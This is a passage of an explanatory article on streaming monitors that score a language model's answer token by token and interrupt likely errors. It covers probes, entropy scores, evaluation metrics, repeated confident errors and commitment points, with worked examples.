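# Streaming error monitors for language models

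## What a streaming error monitor does

A streaming error monitor is a program that runs alongside a large language model, scores the model's answer as it is being written, and interrupts when the score predicts that the answer will be wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, still give false answers in fluent, confident prose. Most methods for catching these errors wait until the answer is complete, then look up its claims, have a second model check them, or ask the first model the same question several times and compare the answers. A monitor can stop a wrong answer partway through, sometimes before the wrong word appears. It will also stop some answers that would have been right, so its usefulness depends on how many answers of each kind it stops.

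Many published monitors need access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download, rather than from the strongest commercial systems.

### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and the answer so far. The surrounding software then picks the most probable token ("greedy" decoding) or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 such passes, and a program can intervene between any two of them.

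Each pass runs through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At every layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which is usually thousands of numbers long. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, and much of the information in that vector doesn't show in the token the software picks. A monitor can use the probabilities alone, in which case its score measures token confidence, or it can use the hidden state.

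The usual tool for the hidden state is a correctness probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict whether the model's answer is or will be right. In its simplest form the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, write it as

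p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights, b the constant and σ the sigmoid function. Suppose the hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.4, −1) and a constant of −0.2. The sum is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the sigmoid turns 0.5 into a score of 0.62. A sum of 3 would give 0.95 and a sum of −3 would give 0.05. To find w and b, researchers collect answers they have already marked right or wrong and adjust both values until the scores fit the marks, leaving the language model unchanged.

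Monitoring adds little time to generation. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports probe times between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.33 seconds for generation. The model computes the hidden state that produces a token before it outputs the token, which leaves a short time to intervene.

### One answer, token by token

In a hypothetical example, a small model receives the question "What is the capital of Australia?" A monitor with a threshold of 0.70 scores each token, and a higher score means a higher risk of error.

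| Token | Model's probability for the token | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| capital | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| of | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Australia | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Sydney | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The score crosses the threshold at "Sydney", which raises the alarm, and the monitor halts generation. In the simplest design, the program then discards the six tokens and shows "I don't know" instead. An interface that displays each token as soon as it is generated would already have shown part of the sentence, so a real deployment has to hold back a few tokens or be ready to retract them.

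A threshold of 0.40 would have set off the alarm one token sooner, at "is", before any false word, but it would also stop more answers that were going to say "Canberra". The model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.88, so a monitor that used only token confidence would probably have let the answer through.

A single token that crosses the threshold triggers an alarm, so an answer's effective score is the highest score of any of its tokens. This makes false alarms more likely in longer answers. If each token in a correct answer had a one in a thousand chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token answer would trigger a false alarm about 39% of the time.

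*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) illustrates a working monitor with a similar sentence, "The capital of France is Zurich". The monitor's risk score crosses 0.70 within about 1.2 tokens of the start of the error, and the monitor saves an average of 18.4 further tokens on false completions. It flags 68.4% of the tokens that belong to a false name or other entity, and 71.8% of all the tokens it flags are of this kind. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) connects this kind of monitoring to "quickest change detection", an old branch of statistical quality control in which a stopping rule must react to a change as fast as possible while rarely raising a false alarm.

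Researchers have checked answers midway since at least 2023, when Varshney, Yao and colleagues, in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, had GPT-3.5 write short articles and checked each sentence before the next one began. Their program picked out the key concepts in the sentence, used the lowest token probability within each concept as a sign of uncertainty, looked up the doubtful ones on the web, and repaired the sentence if the search contradicted it. The share of false sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. They didn't wait until the end because one false sentence made further false sentences more likely. In 2025, other researchers had a second language model verify and correct the text while the first was still producing it. That same year, Obeso and colleagues' token-level probes removed the need for a second model or a search at run time.

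### What makes an error confident

The "Sydney" answer is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer given without a hedge. "Confident" describes the wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. The paper argues for treating such errors separately because a plainly stated falsehood gives the reader no cue to check it.

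A wrong answer can have high token confidence. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of trivia-style questions. They selected questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly, then reworded the prompts until it answered incorrectly. Between 9% and 43% of the resulting errors had high certainty. Sampling again does not always expose an error either. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, though not necessarily in the same words, across 15 further samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors on science questions held steady or rose slightly with model size, while the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply. If that pattern holds, uncertainty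 will become less useful for detecting the remaining errors as models grow.

A hedged error, such as "I think it is Sydney, but I am not certain", is still wrong, but it warns the reader. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" do not reliably match a model's internal confidence. Many errors also come without a warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge.

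Researchers do not always apply these distinctions when they count errors. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. It counts a wrong answer as incorrect even when the model hedges. Kim and colleagues instead group hedged answers with abstentions. In their audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. These choices also affect detectors' scores. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods on two models, the detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors, so part of a detector's apparent skill may come from flagging answers in which the model already expresses uncertainty.

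### Counting gains and losses on 100 questions

Suppose a model without a monitor answers all 100 questions it is given and gets 60 right. The table shows the results for the same answers when a monitor stops each one that crosses its threshold and replaces it with "I don't know". The figures are again invented.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Overall accuracy | Attempt rate | Conditional accuracy |
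|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Threshold 0.70 | 54 | 16 | 30 | 54% | 70% | 77% |
| Threshold 0.40 | 36 | 6 | 58 | 36% | 42% | 86% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly, with abstentions counting as not correct. The attempt rate is the share of all questions that it answers, correctly or not. Conditional accuracy is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. At the threshold of 0.70, it is 54 out of 70.

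Conditional accuracy rises down the table while overall accuracy falls. Conditional accuracy rises because the monitor withholds answers that are much less accurate than the full set of 100. At 0.70, it stops 30 answers, of which only 6 were right. If the monitor only withholds answers, overall accuracy can stay level or fall but cannot rise, because a withheld answer never counts as correct. Conditional accuracy alone is therefore easy to inflate, since a system that answered one question in a hundred and got it right would score 100%.

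Real systems differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. Neither had an external monitor, but the arithmetic is the same. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini has higher overall accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking-mini has higher conditional accuracy (about 46% to 24%) and made about a third as many errors.

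Recall and the false-alarm rate describe the monitor itself. Recall is the share of wrong answers that it catches. At the threshold of 0.70, the wrong answers drop from 40 to 16, so recall is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it stops, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. To count false alarms, an experimenter must know how the interrupted answers would have ended. The experimenter can let the model finish every answer, store the text and replay it past the monitor. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this for a related kind of program in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*.

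The harm from a monitor's false alarms depends on how accurate the model already is. If a model gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong, a monitor with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate removes 6 wrong answers and 9 right ones. A monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate can still be useful on a weaker model, which gives more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

Lowering the threshold to 0.40 raises recall to 85% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 40 wrong and 60 right answers in the example make 2,400 pairs, and the two thresholds divide the answers into three bands. The wrong answer is in a higher band than the right one in 1,656 pairs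 and in the same band in 540. Counting each tie as half gives 1,926 out of 2,400, an AUROC of about 0.80. *Wrong with Confidence* found that the presence or absence of hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. But a deployed monitor runs at one threshold, and two monitors with equal AUROC can differ a good deal at the low false-alarm rates that most users would accept.

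The commonly used "hallucination rate" from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a public benchmark of factual recall, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The invented model without a monitor has a hallucination rate of 100%, since it never abstains, and the threshold of 0.70 lowers the rate to 35% (16 out of 46). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate on the benchmark in late 2026, at 4%. This means that wrong answers made up 4% of the responses that were not correct, not 4% of all the model's answers.

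### Stopping because the answer is ready

Early-stopping methods also watch a model's output or hidden states and cut generation short, but they do so to save tokens. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often continue after they have found the answer. An early-stopping method ends the working once it seems sufficient, inserts the marker that closes the thinking section, and has the model answer from what it has written. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on open reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to judge the intermediate answers in the working. Stopping once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer was high enough cut token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. *LYNX* (2025) applies a similar idea but can stop only at words such as "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively".

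An early-stopping method and an error monitor can use the same probe. The early-stopping method ends the reasoning and gives the answer when the probe puts the chance of a right answer at, for example, 95%, while the error monitor raises an alarm when the probe puts it at 5%. Early stopping doesn't change the attempt rate, and it typically fails by ending the reasoning too soon and losing a right answer. Any tokens an error monitor saves are a by-product, so a 24% saving in tokens doesn't show how many wrong answers a monitor would remove.

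Early stopping and error monitoring also require different information from a score taken partway through. Nguyen and colleagues forced selected reasoning models to answer at random points in their reasoning and found that the answers switched between right and wrong more often than their estimate of random variation could explain. An early-stopping method only has to judge whether the current answer is right, but an error monitor that detects a wrong answer must also predict whether the model would correct it by the end.

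## Choosing the signal to read

Scores from next-token probabilities need no training data. Probes on the hidden states usually predict errors better, but they need labeled answers for training. Their advantage is large on long factual text and small, or even reversed, on short trivia answers. Both signals are worse at detecting errors that the model repeats every time it is asked the same question.

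### Scores from the next-token probabilities

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. If p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t, the entropy is

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v).

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Perplexity, a related score, uses only the probability of the token the software picked.

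Top-k token confidence looks at the k most probable candidates. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, takes the definition from an earlier method named DeepConf:

c_t = −(1/k) Σ_{j=1..k} log p_t^(j),

where p_t^(1) is the largest probability, p_t^(2) the second largest, and so on, with k = 20. The minus sign can look backwards. When one candidate dominates, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so c_t is high. High entropy means high risk, while high c_t means low risk.

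Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, and the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.88 and the other three 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. With natural logarithms and k = 4, the entropy is 0.49 and the token confidence is 2.52. If all four tokens had a probability of 0.25, both scores would be 1.39. Neither score depends on which token has the 0.88, so a model that gave "Canberra" 0.88 and the others the same small probabilities would get the same scores. This makes confident errors hard to detect with token confidence.

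Single tokens fluctuate a lot, so DeepConf averages over a sliding window of w tokens and keeps the lowest average:

y_t = (1/w) Σ_{i=t−w+1..t} c_i, and s = min_t y_t.

With token confidences of 3, 3, 1, 2 and 3 and a window of two tokens, the averages are 3, 2, 1.5 and 2.5, so s is the lowest of these, 1.5. DeepConf uses a window of 2,048 tokens and can stop an answer as soon as the average falls below a threshold. If the whole answer is shorter than the window, s is the mean confidence.

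Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. To apply it to long text, Obeso and colleagues sampled ten continuations from the point just before each name or date. That is far too slow for a monitor that has to keep up with generation, but the method is still useful for comparison.

### Training a probe on labeled entities

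For token i, the linear probe's score is

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b),

with h_i taken from one chosen layer. Most of the work goes into getting labels for individual tokens.

Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for long factual answers. They added about ten times as many of their own, on specialist topics, biographies, academic citations and court cases. They told each model to include as many names, dates and numbers as possible, which produced plenty of false details to learn from. Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model with web search, picked out the entities in each answer (people, organizations, places, dates, quantities and citations) and looked them up. It marked each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and the researchers counted the last two as false.

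The labels cover entities rather than whole claims because an entity occupies a definite run of tokens, or span, so a monitor can score it as it appears, without waiting for the sentence to end. But entity labels can miss a false claim when a sentence connects two real people through an event that never happened, because no single entity is false. The labeler sometimes handled such cases by marking a whole phrase.

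Labels on spans create a problem of their own. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token is wrong, yet all of the tokens carry the label "false". A probe that had to score every one of them highly would learn to flag harmless words such as "born". The training loss therefore has two parts:

L_probe = (1 − ω) Σ_i a_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max_{i in s} p_i).

BCE is binary cross-entropy, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). It is small when the score p is close to the label y (1 for false, 0 for supported). The first sum runs over all tokens, with a weight a_i of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside entities. The second sum runs over spans and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

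Suppose a span has scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. If the entity is false, the span term is −log 0.9, or 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the entity is real, the term is −log 0.1, or 2.30, so every token in a real entity has to score low. During training, ω moves from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative one in each span. The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model.

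### Adapters and the penalty for changing the model

A linear probe can only use information that the hidden state already encodes linearly, so Obeso and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Training adjusts B and A along with the probe, which changes the hidden states so that false entities are easier to detect.

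The adapted model also writes the answers, however, so the adapters can change the text that the monitor is supposed to check. A penalty limits this:

L_total = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_reg.

One version of L_reg is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the adapted and original models, which is zero when the two are identical.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a plain linear probe left the model unchanged and reached an AUROC of 0.85 on LongFact. Adapters trained without a penalty detected false entities better but changed the model's output substantially. Adding the KL penalty at λ = 0.5 kept most of the gain in detection, with an AUROC of 0.89 and a divergence of only 0.0046. GPT-4.1, as judge, rated the adapted model's answers above the original's 52.8% of the time, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 71.2%.

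Some models adapted with little or no penalty began to express uncertainty more often. Users might welcome that, but it complicates evaluation, because a drop in errors could come from the changed model rather than the monitor's alarms.

### Detection results on four kinds of question

The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by recall at a 10% false-alarm rate.

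| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71, 30% | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65, 24% | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84, 55% | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69, 32% | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

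The probes do clearly better on long text, and they still perform well on medical questions, which they never trained on. But these rows measure false alarms per entity, not per answer, and a 10% rate is high for a monitor that stops at the first alarm. If an answer had 20 correct entities and the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88%. Obeso and colleagues also consider the recall on long text too low for production use.

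The TriviaQA figures make every method look better than it would on unfiltered questions. The researchers asked each question five times and removed borderline cases by keeping only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. The advantage of probes also depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.94 on TriviaQA and the linear probe scored 0.92, although the adapted probe was still best at 0.97. For short factual answers from a small model, a score that needs no training can match a simple probe.

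The MATH results are the most surprising, because the training data contained no math and the solutions contain no entities to check. The researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. The adapted probe has the higher AUROC, but the linear probe catches more wrong solutions at a 10% false-alarm rate, so it is the better choice for a monitor running at that rate.

The reliability of the long-text figures depends on the labels. To test the labeling program, the researchers planted 904 factual errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. The program caught 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in the unchanged text. At those rates, if a quarter of all entities were false, about 37% of the entities labeled false would be correct. In a separate check of 50 entities from real answers, a human agreed with 84% of the labels.

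The same program labeled the training and test data, which can distort the results in either direction. Random labeling mistakes would pull the measured AUROC down toward 0.5. Systematic mistakes, such as flagging real but obscure citations, could push it up, since the probe can learn them. TriviaQA and MATH provide a check because their labels come from known answers, and the probes do well on both.

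A more complex probe may not help much. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained a small neural network on the same kind of labels for Qwen2.5-7B. On LongFact, they report an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.90 for a linear probe and 0.51 for entropy. But at a 10% false-alarm rate, the neural network's recall was only 70%, against 69% for the linear probe. For each probe, their table gives the same four-digit value for AUROC and accuracy, so one of those columns is probably a mistake.

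### Errors that the model repeats

These averages don't show how a detector handles self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. To test this, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one set, all the wrong answers were self-consistent, and in the other, they all varied between samples. The two sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models and two question datasets, one on science and one on trivia.

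| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Every detector performs worse on errors selected because all the samples agree. Semantic entropy drops to chance or below, but this follows almost directly from the selection, since agreement counts as a sign of safety under that measure. The worse performance of token probability is more informative because the selection doesn't require it. On several of the models, token probability was no better than guessing.

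The probes lose the least and remain useful, but they do worse on unfamiliar questions. Averaged over the four models, training a probe on the other question set lowers its AUROC by about 0.02 on inconsistent errors and about 0.06 on self-consistent ones. The probes also read the last token of a finished answer, so a streaming monitor would have less information.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for this dependence. They trained ten small open models, each with adapters and a linear probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They then compared the predictions with two quantities. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The other was output consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are on any option:

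Con = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy over the M options. If a model gives a wrong option 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A useful monitor has to follow the first number.

Training raised the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.04, when the untrained models stated their confidence in words, to 0.73. But on most subjects, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and the model badly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option.

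The exception was arithmetic, where the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered different specialties from the training set. When the researchers gave the arithmetic-trained models science or medical questions, the predictions followed consistency again. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency.

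So a probe seems to learn two things. One is a general measure of how confident the model is in an answer, which carries over to new subjects but misses confident errors. The other is where this particular model tends to be wrong, which can catch confident errors but only on questions similar to those in the probe's training data. The study used multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so the balance between the two may differ in longer answers. The study also trained adapters without a penalty, after which the adapted models could no longer answer questions at all.

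*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found a similar limit in models that answer questions about images. It trained three such models on their own past accuracy and tested them on task types left out of the training. The models learned roughly how accurate they were overall, but when comparing two task types, they correctly identified which was harder for them only 39% to 63% of the time, around chance.

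A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. With training and test questions from the same set, AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Even 3-billion-parameter second models helped slightly when checking a 7-billion-parameter model. The probe on a 70-billion-parameter second model reached 0.87 alone, compared with 0.83 for the smaller model's own probe.

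### Token confidence and the length of the answer

Token confidence has a further problem in long reasoning. Mallappa had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solve 500 math problems 16 times each, then tested how well DeepConf's minimum windowed confidence separated right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Because shorter attempts are more often right, Mallappa also ranked the attempts by length alone.

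| Score | MATH500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (grade-school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Windowed minimum of confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Windowed minimum, length effect removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone did better than confidence on one set and about as well on the other. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the confidence score from the logarithm of the length and used only the residuals, which performed at chance.

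This happens largely because the signal is a minimum. A longer answer has more windows, so the lowest windowed average tends to be lower even if nothing has gone wrong. The effect matters because confidence drifts slowly, and averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't remove the drift. If confidence varied independently from token to token, the averaging would shrink the noise by a factor of about 45, and the effect would hardly matter. As single MATH500 attempts grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, their windowed minimum fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same attempts, which removes the drift but keeps the values, it fell by only 0.15.

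In a streaming monitor, this makes a fixed threshold easier to cross the longer the model writes. Many of the extra alarms will occur on hard problems that need long solutions. A monitor with a shorter window could interrupt a model that is about to correct itself. Confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait", where the model starts to recheck its work, and takes about 50 tokens to recover. This dip has the same shape in right and wrong attempts.

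The audit covers one small model, and only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong finished attempts to compare. DeepConf's reported gains come from much larger models on harder problems. Comparing attempts within each problem also leaves out anything confidence might reveal about which problems are hard, which a monitor could use. The results show that any such score needs a comparison with length, not that token confidence is useless. Probes need the same comparison. The MATH results of Obeso and colleagues use the highest score in the whole solution, which also tends to grow with length.

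*ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden states with token confidence as signals for stopping a model's reasoning early. Its detector reads the model's hidden states, keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, and ends the reasoning once the model seems to have reached a sufficient solution. On 100 MATH500 problems, Qwen3-8B got 90.3% right without the detector and 90.7% right with it, while using about half as many tokens. When a moving average of token confidence over 16 tokens replaced the detector, accuracy fell to 70.0% at one threshold and 67.7% at another, because the new trigger stopped the reasoning during confident steps in the middle of a derivation.

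That trigger stops on high confidence, so the experiment doesn't test whether low confidence predicts errors. It does show that a run of confident tokens is poor evidence of a finished, correct solution. In one of the paper's examples, a stopping rule based on entropy fails in the same way. Qwen3-8B was asked how a mutation far from an enzyme's active site could affect the enzyme. It wrote the correct explanation, then replaced it with a false one. The rule stopped the reasoning at that point, with entropy at 0.000075, and the answer was wrong.

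Hidden states held more information about correctness than the words did in a study by Wang and colleagues. They looked at 725 answers reached in written solutions, 29 of them wrong, and trained a probe on the hidden states of the 20 tokens after each answer. The probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.87, while a classifier that used only the words reached 0.54. Within the 11 responses that contained both a wrong solution and a later correct one, the probe reached 0.85, so problem difficulty can't explain the result. With so few wrong answers, the exact figures are uncertain.

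But a simple linear classifier was not enough for ROM's own task. When one replaced the running memory, the detector rarely fired and saved few tokens. The full detector has about 20 million parameters for Qwen3-8B and adds less than 0.5% to the time for each token, so a monitor can use a more elaborate detector than a linear probe with little slowdown if the task requires it.

### Choosing by access, labels and compute

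The choice of signal depends first on what the model's provider exposes. If it returns only token probabilities, entropy or top-k confidence is the only option that keeps pace with generation. Either is reasonable for short factual answers but weak for long text. In long reasoning, the developer should check that the score predicts errors better than length alone before relying on it. Semantic entropy is too slow to run alongside generation, and its advantage is modest. On Llama-3.3-70B's long factual answers, it had about the same AUROC as plain token entropy, though at a 10% false-alarm rate it caught 39% of the false entities, compared with 30% for token entropy.

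A linear probe is the natural starting point when hidden states are available, and most of the effort goes into labeling the training data. Labeling is easy when the questions have known answers. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a scorer with about 2 million parameters on a model's own math solutions, marked only as right or wrong. The scorer reads the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step, and it matched or beat a text-based checker with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 comparisons. However, the comparisons tested picking the best of several finished solutions, not interrupting a solution in progress.

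Long factual text takes more work to label because a person or program has to look up each entity. Short trivia answers are a poor substitute. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on them scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long text than probes trained on long text. Developers can reuse the labeled answers that Obeso and colleagues released, even for a different model. But a monitor meant to catch confident errors should also be trained on some labels from the model and subjects it will cover, so that its probe can learn which of that model's confident answers are wrong.

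Adapters make sense for a team that can retrain and retest its model. On long text, their AUROC was about 0.03 to 0.04 higher than a linear probe's. The team should include the KL penalty. It should also measure the adapted model's accuracy with the monitor switched off, to separate the effect of the adapters from that of the alarms.

A second model is the most direct remedy for self-consistent errors, but it requires the most computation because it would have to process every token the first model writes. Tan and colleagues tested it only on finished short answers, and the best results came from second models much larger than the one they checked. A developer who can run a 70-billion-parameter model alongside a 7-billion-parameter one should first measure how many of the errors would disappear if the larger model answered the questions itself.

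## How early an error can be forecast

Probes can predict wrong answers better than chance within the first few dozen tokens, and sometimes from the question alone. Much of this early predictive power comes from detecting hard questions rather than errors in a particular answer. A high AUROC also doesn't show that a monitor warns early, because alarms that come after the error can also raise the score.

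### The commitment point

An early mistake becomes part of the input for every token that follows, so it helps to catch an error before the commitment point, the place after which the model rarely changes its approach or conclusion. A correction before that point can still change the result, and there is less text to discard. But an early score is based on less of the answer, so it will usually be less accurate than a later one.

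*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed how an early mistake can produce others. On its three sets of questions, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Many of the later errors therefore came from justifying the first answer rather than from missing knowledge.

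Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, looked for a similar pattern in longer answers. In their system, Streaming-VR, a second model checks each sentence as the first model finishes it. They counted a faulty answer as "derailed" if every sentence after the first false one was also false. Among Llama-3.1-8B's faulty answers, 26.3% derailed on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and 48.9% on QuoteSum, where answers combine several sources. They conclude that early wrong tokens make later sentences more likely to be wrong.

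The counts fit that conclusion but don't establish it. A model that knows little about a topic can write several false sentences in a row without any of them causing the next. An answer whose only false sentence is the last also seems to meet the definition, and the answers in the main tests were short, averaging about 70 to 160 tokens. The checker adds uncertainty because its training passages never had a false sentence before the one it was judging. A causal test would correct the first false sentence, let the model continue, and compare the new ending with the old one.

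In written reasoning, researchers can look for the commitment point directly by cutting the text off after each sentence and forcing the model to answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models of 14 to 26 billion parameters on math, science and logic problems. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B-A4B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

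They then altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The final answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the jump, but in only 61% when they came before it. The design may explain part of this gap, because the solutions with early changes ended at the jump, leaving the model no later steps in which to recover.

Scalena and colleagues kept only reasoning that raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so their results mostly describe how models settle on right answers. Models often settle on wrong answers later than on right ones. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about images. The model had settled on its eventual wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of those errors.

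The commitment point also depends on the task, so no fixed number of tokens can serve as the deadline for an alarm. *Reasoning Theater*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy recall questions, the probes often succeeded from the start of the reasoning. On hard science questions, their accuracy started low and rose gradually. In written arithmetic, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that stable commitment came near the end, even when the model could sometimes give the right answer straight from the prompt. That study counted a model as committed only once its answer was right and stayed right at every later checkpoint.

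Detecting commitment is also different from detecting an error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B simple yes-or-no questions about sums and had it state the verdict on the last line. Before each token, they computed

δ = S(yes) − S(no),

where S is the log-probability that the model would continue with that verdict. They placed commitment at the first token where δ favored the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%, and never switched sides afterwards. On average, this came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was readable. But it also happened in eight answers that were wrong, with an average lead of about 19 tokens. And only someone who has seen the rest of the answer can tell that δ never switched, so a live monitor would not have had the full lead.

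### Right answers that the model abandons

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested whether a model that has reached the right answer keeps it, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on competition math. At checkpoints every 512 tokens, they made the model answer on a separate branch while the original reasoning continued. They found 379 solutions with a right answer at some checkpoint within the first 2,048 tokens. They then sampled four new continuations from the first such checkpoint in each solution.

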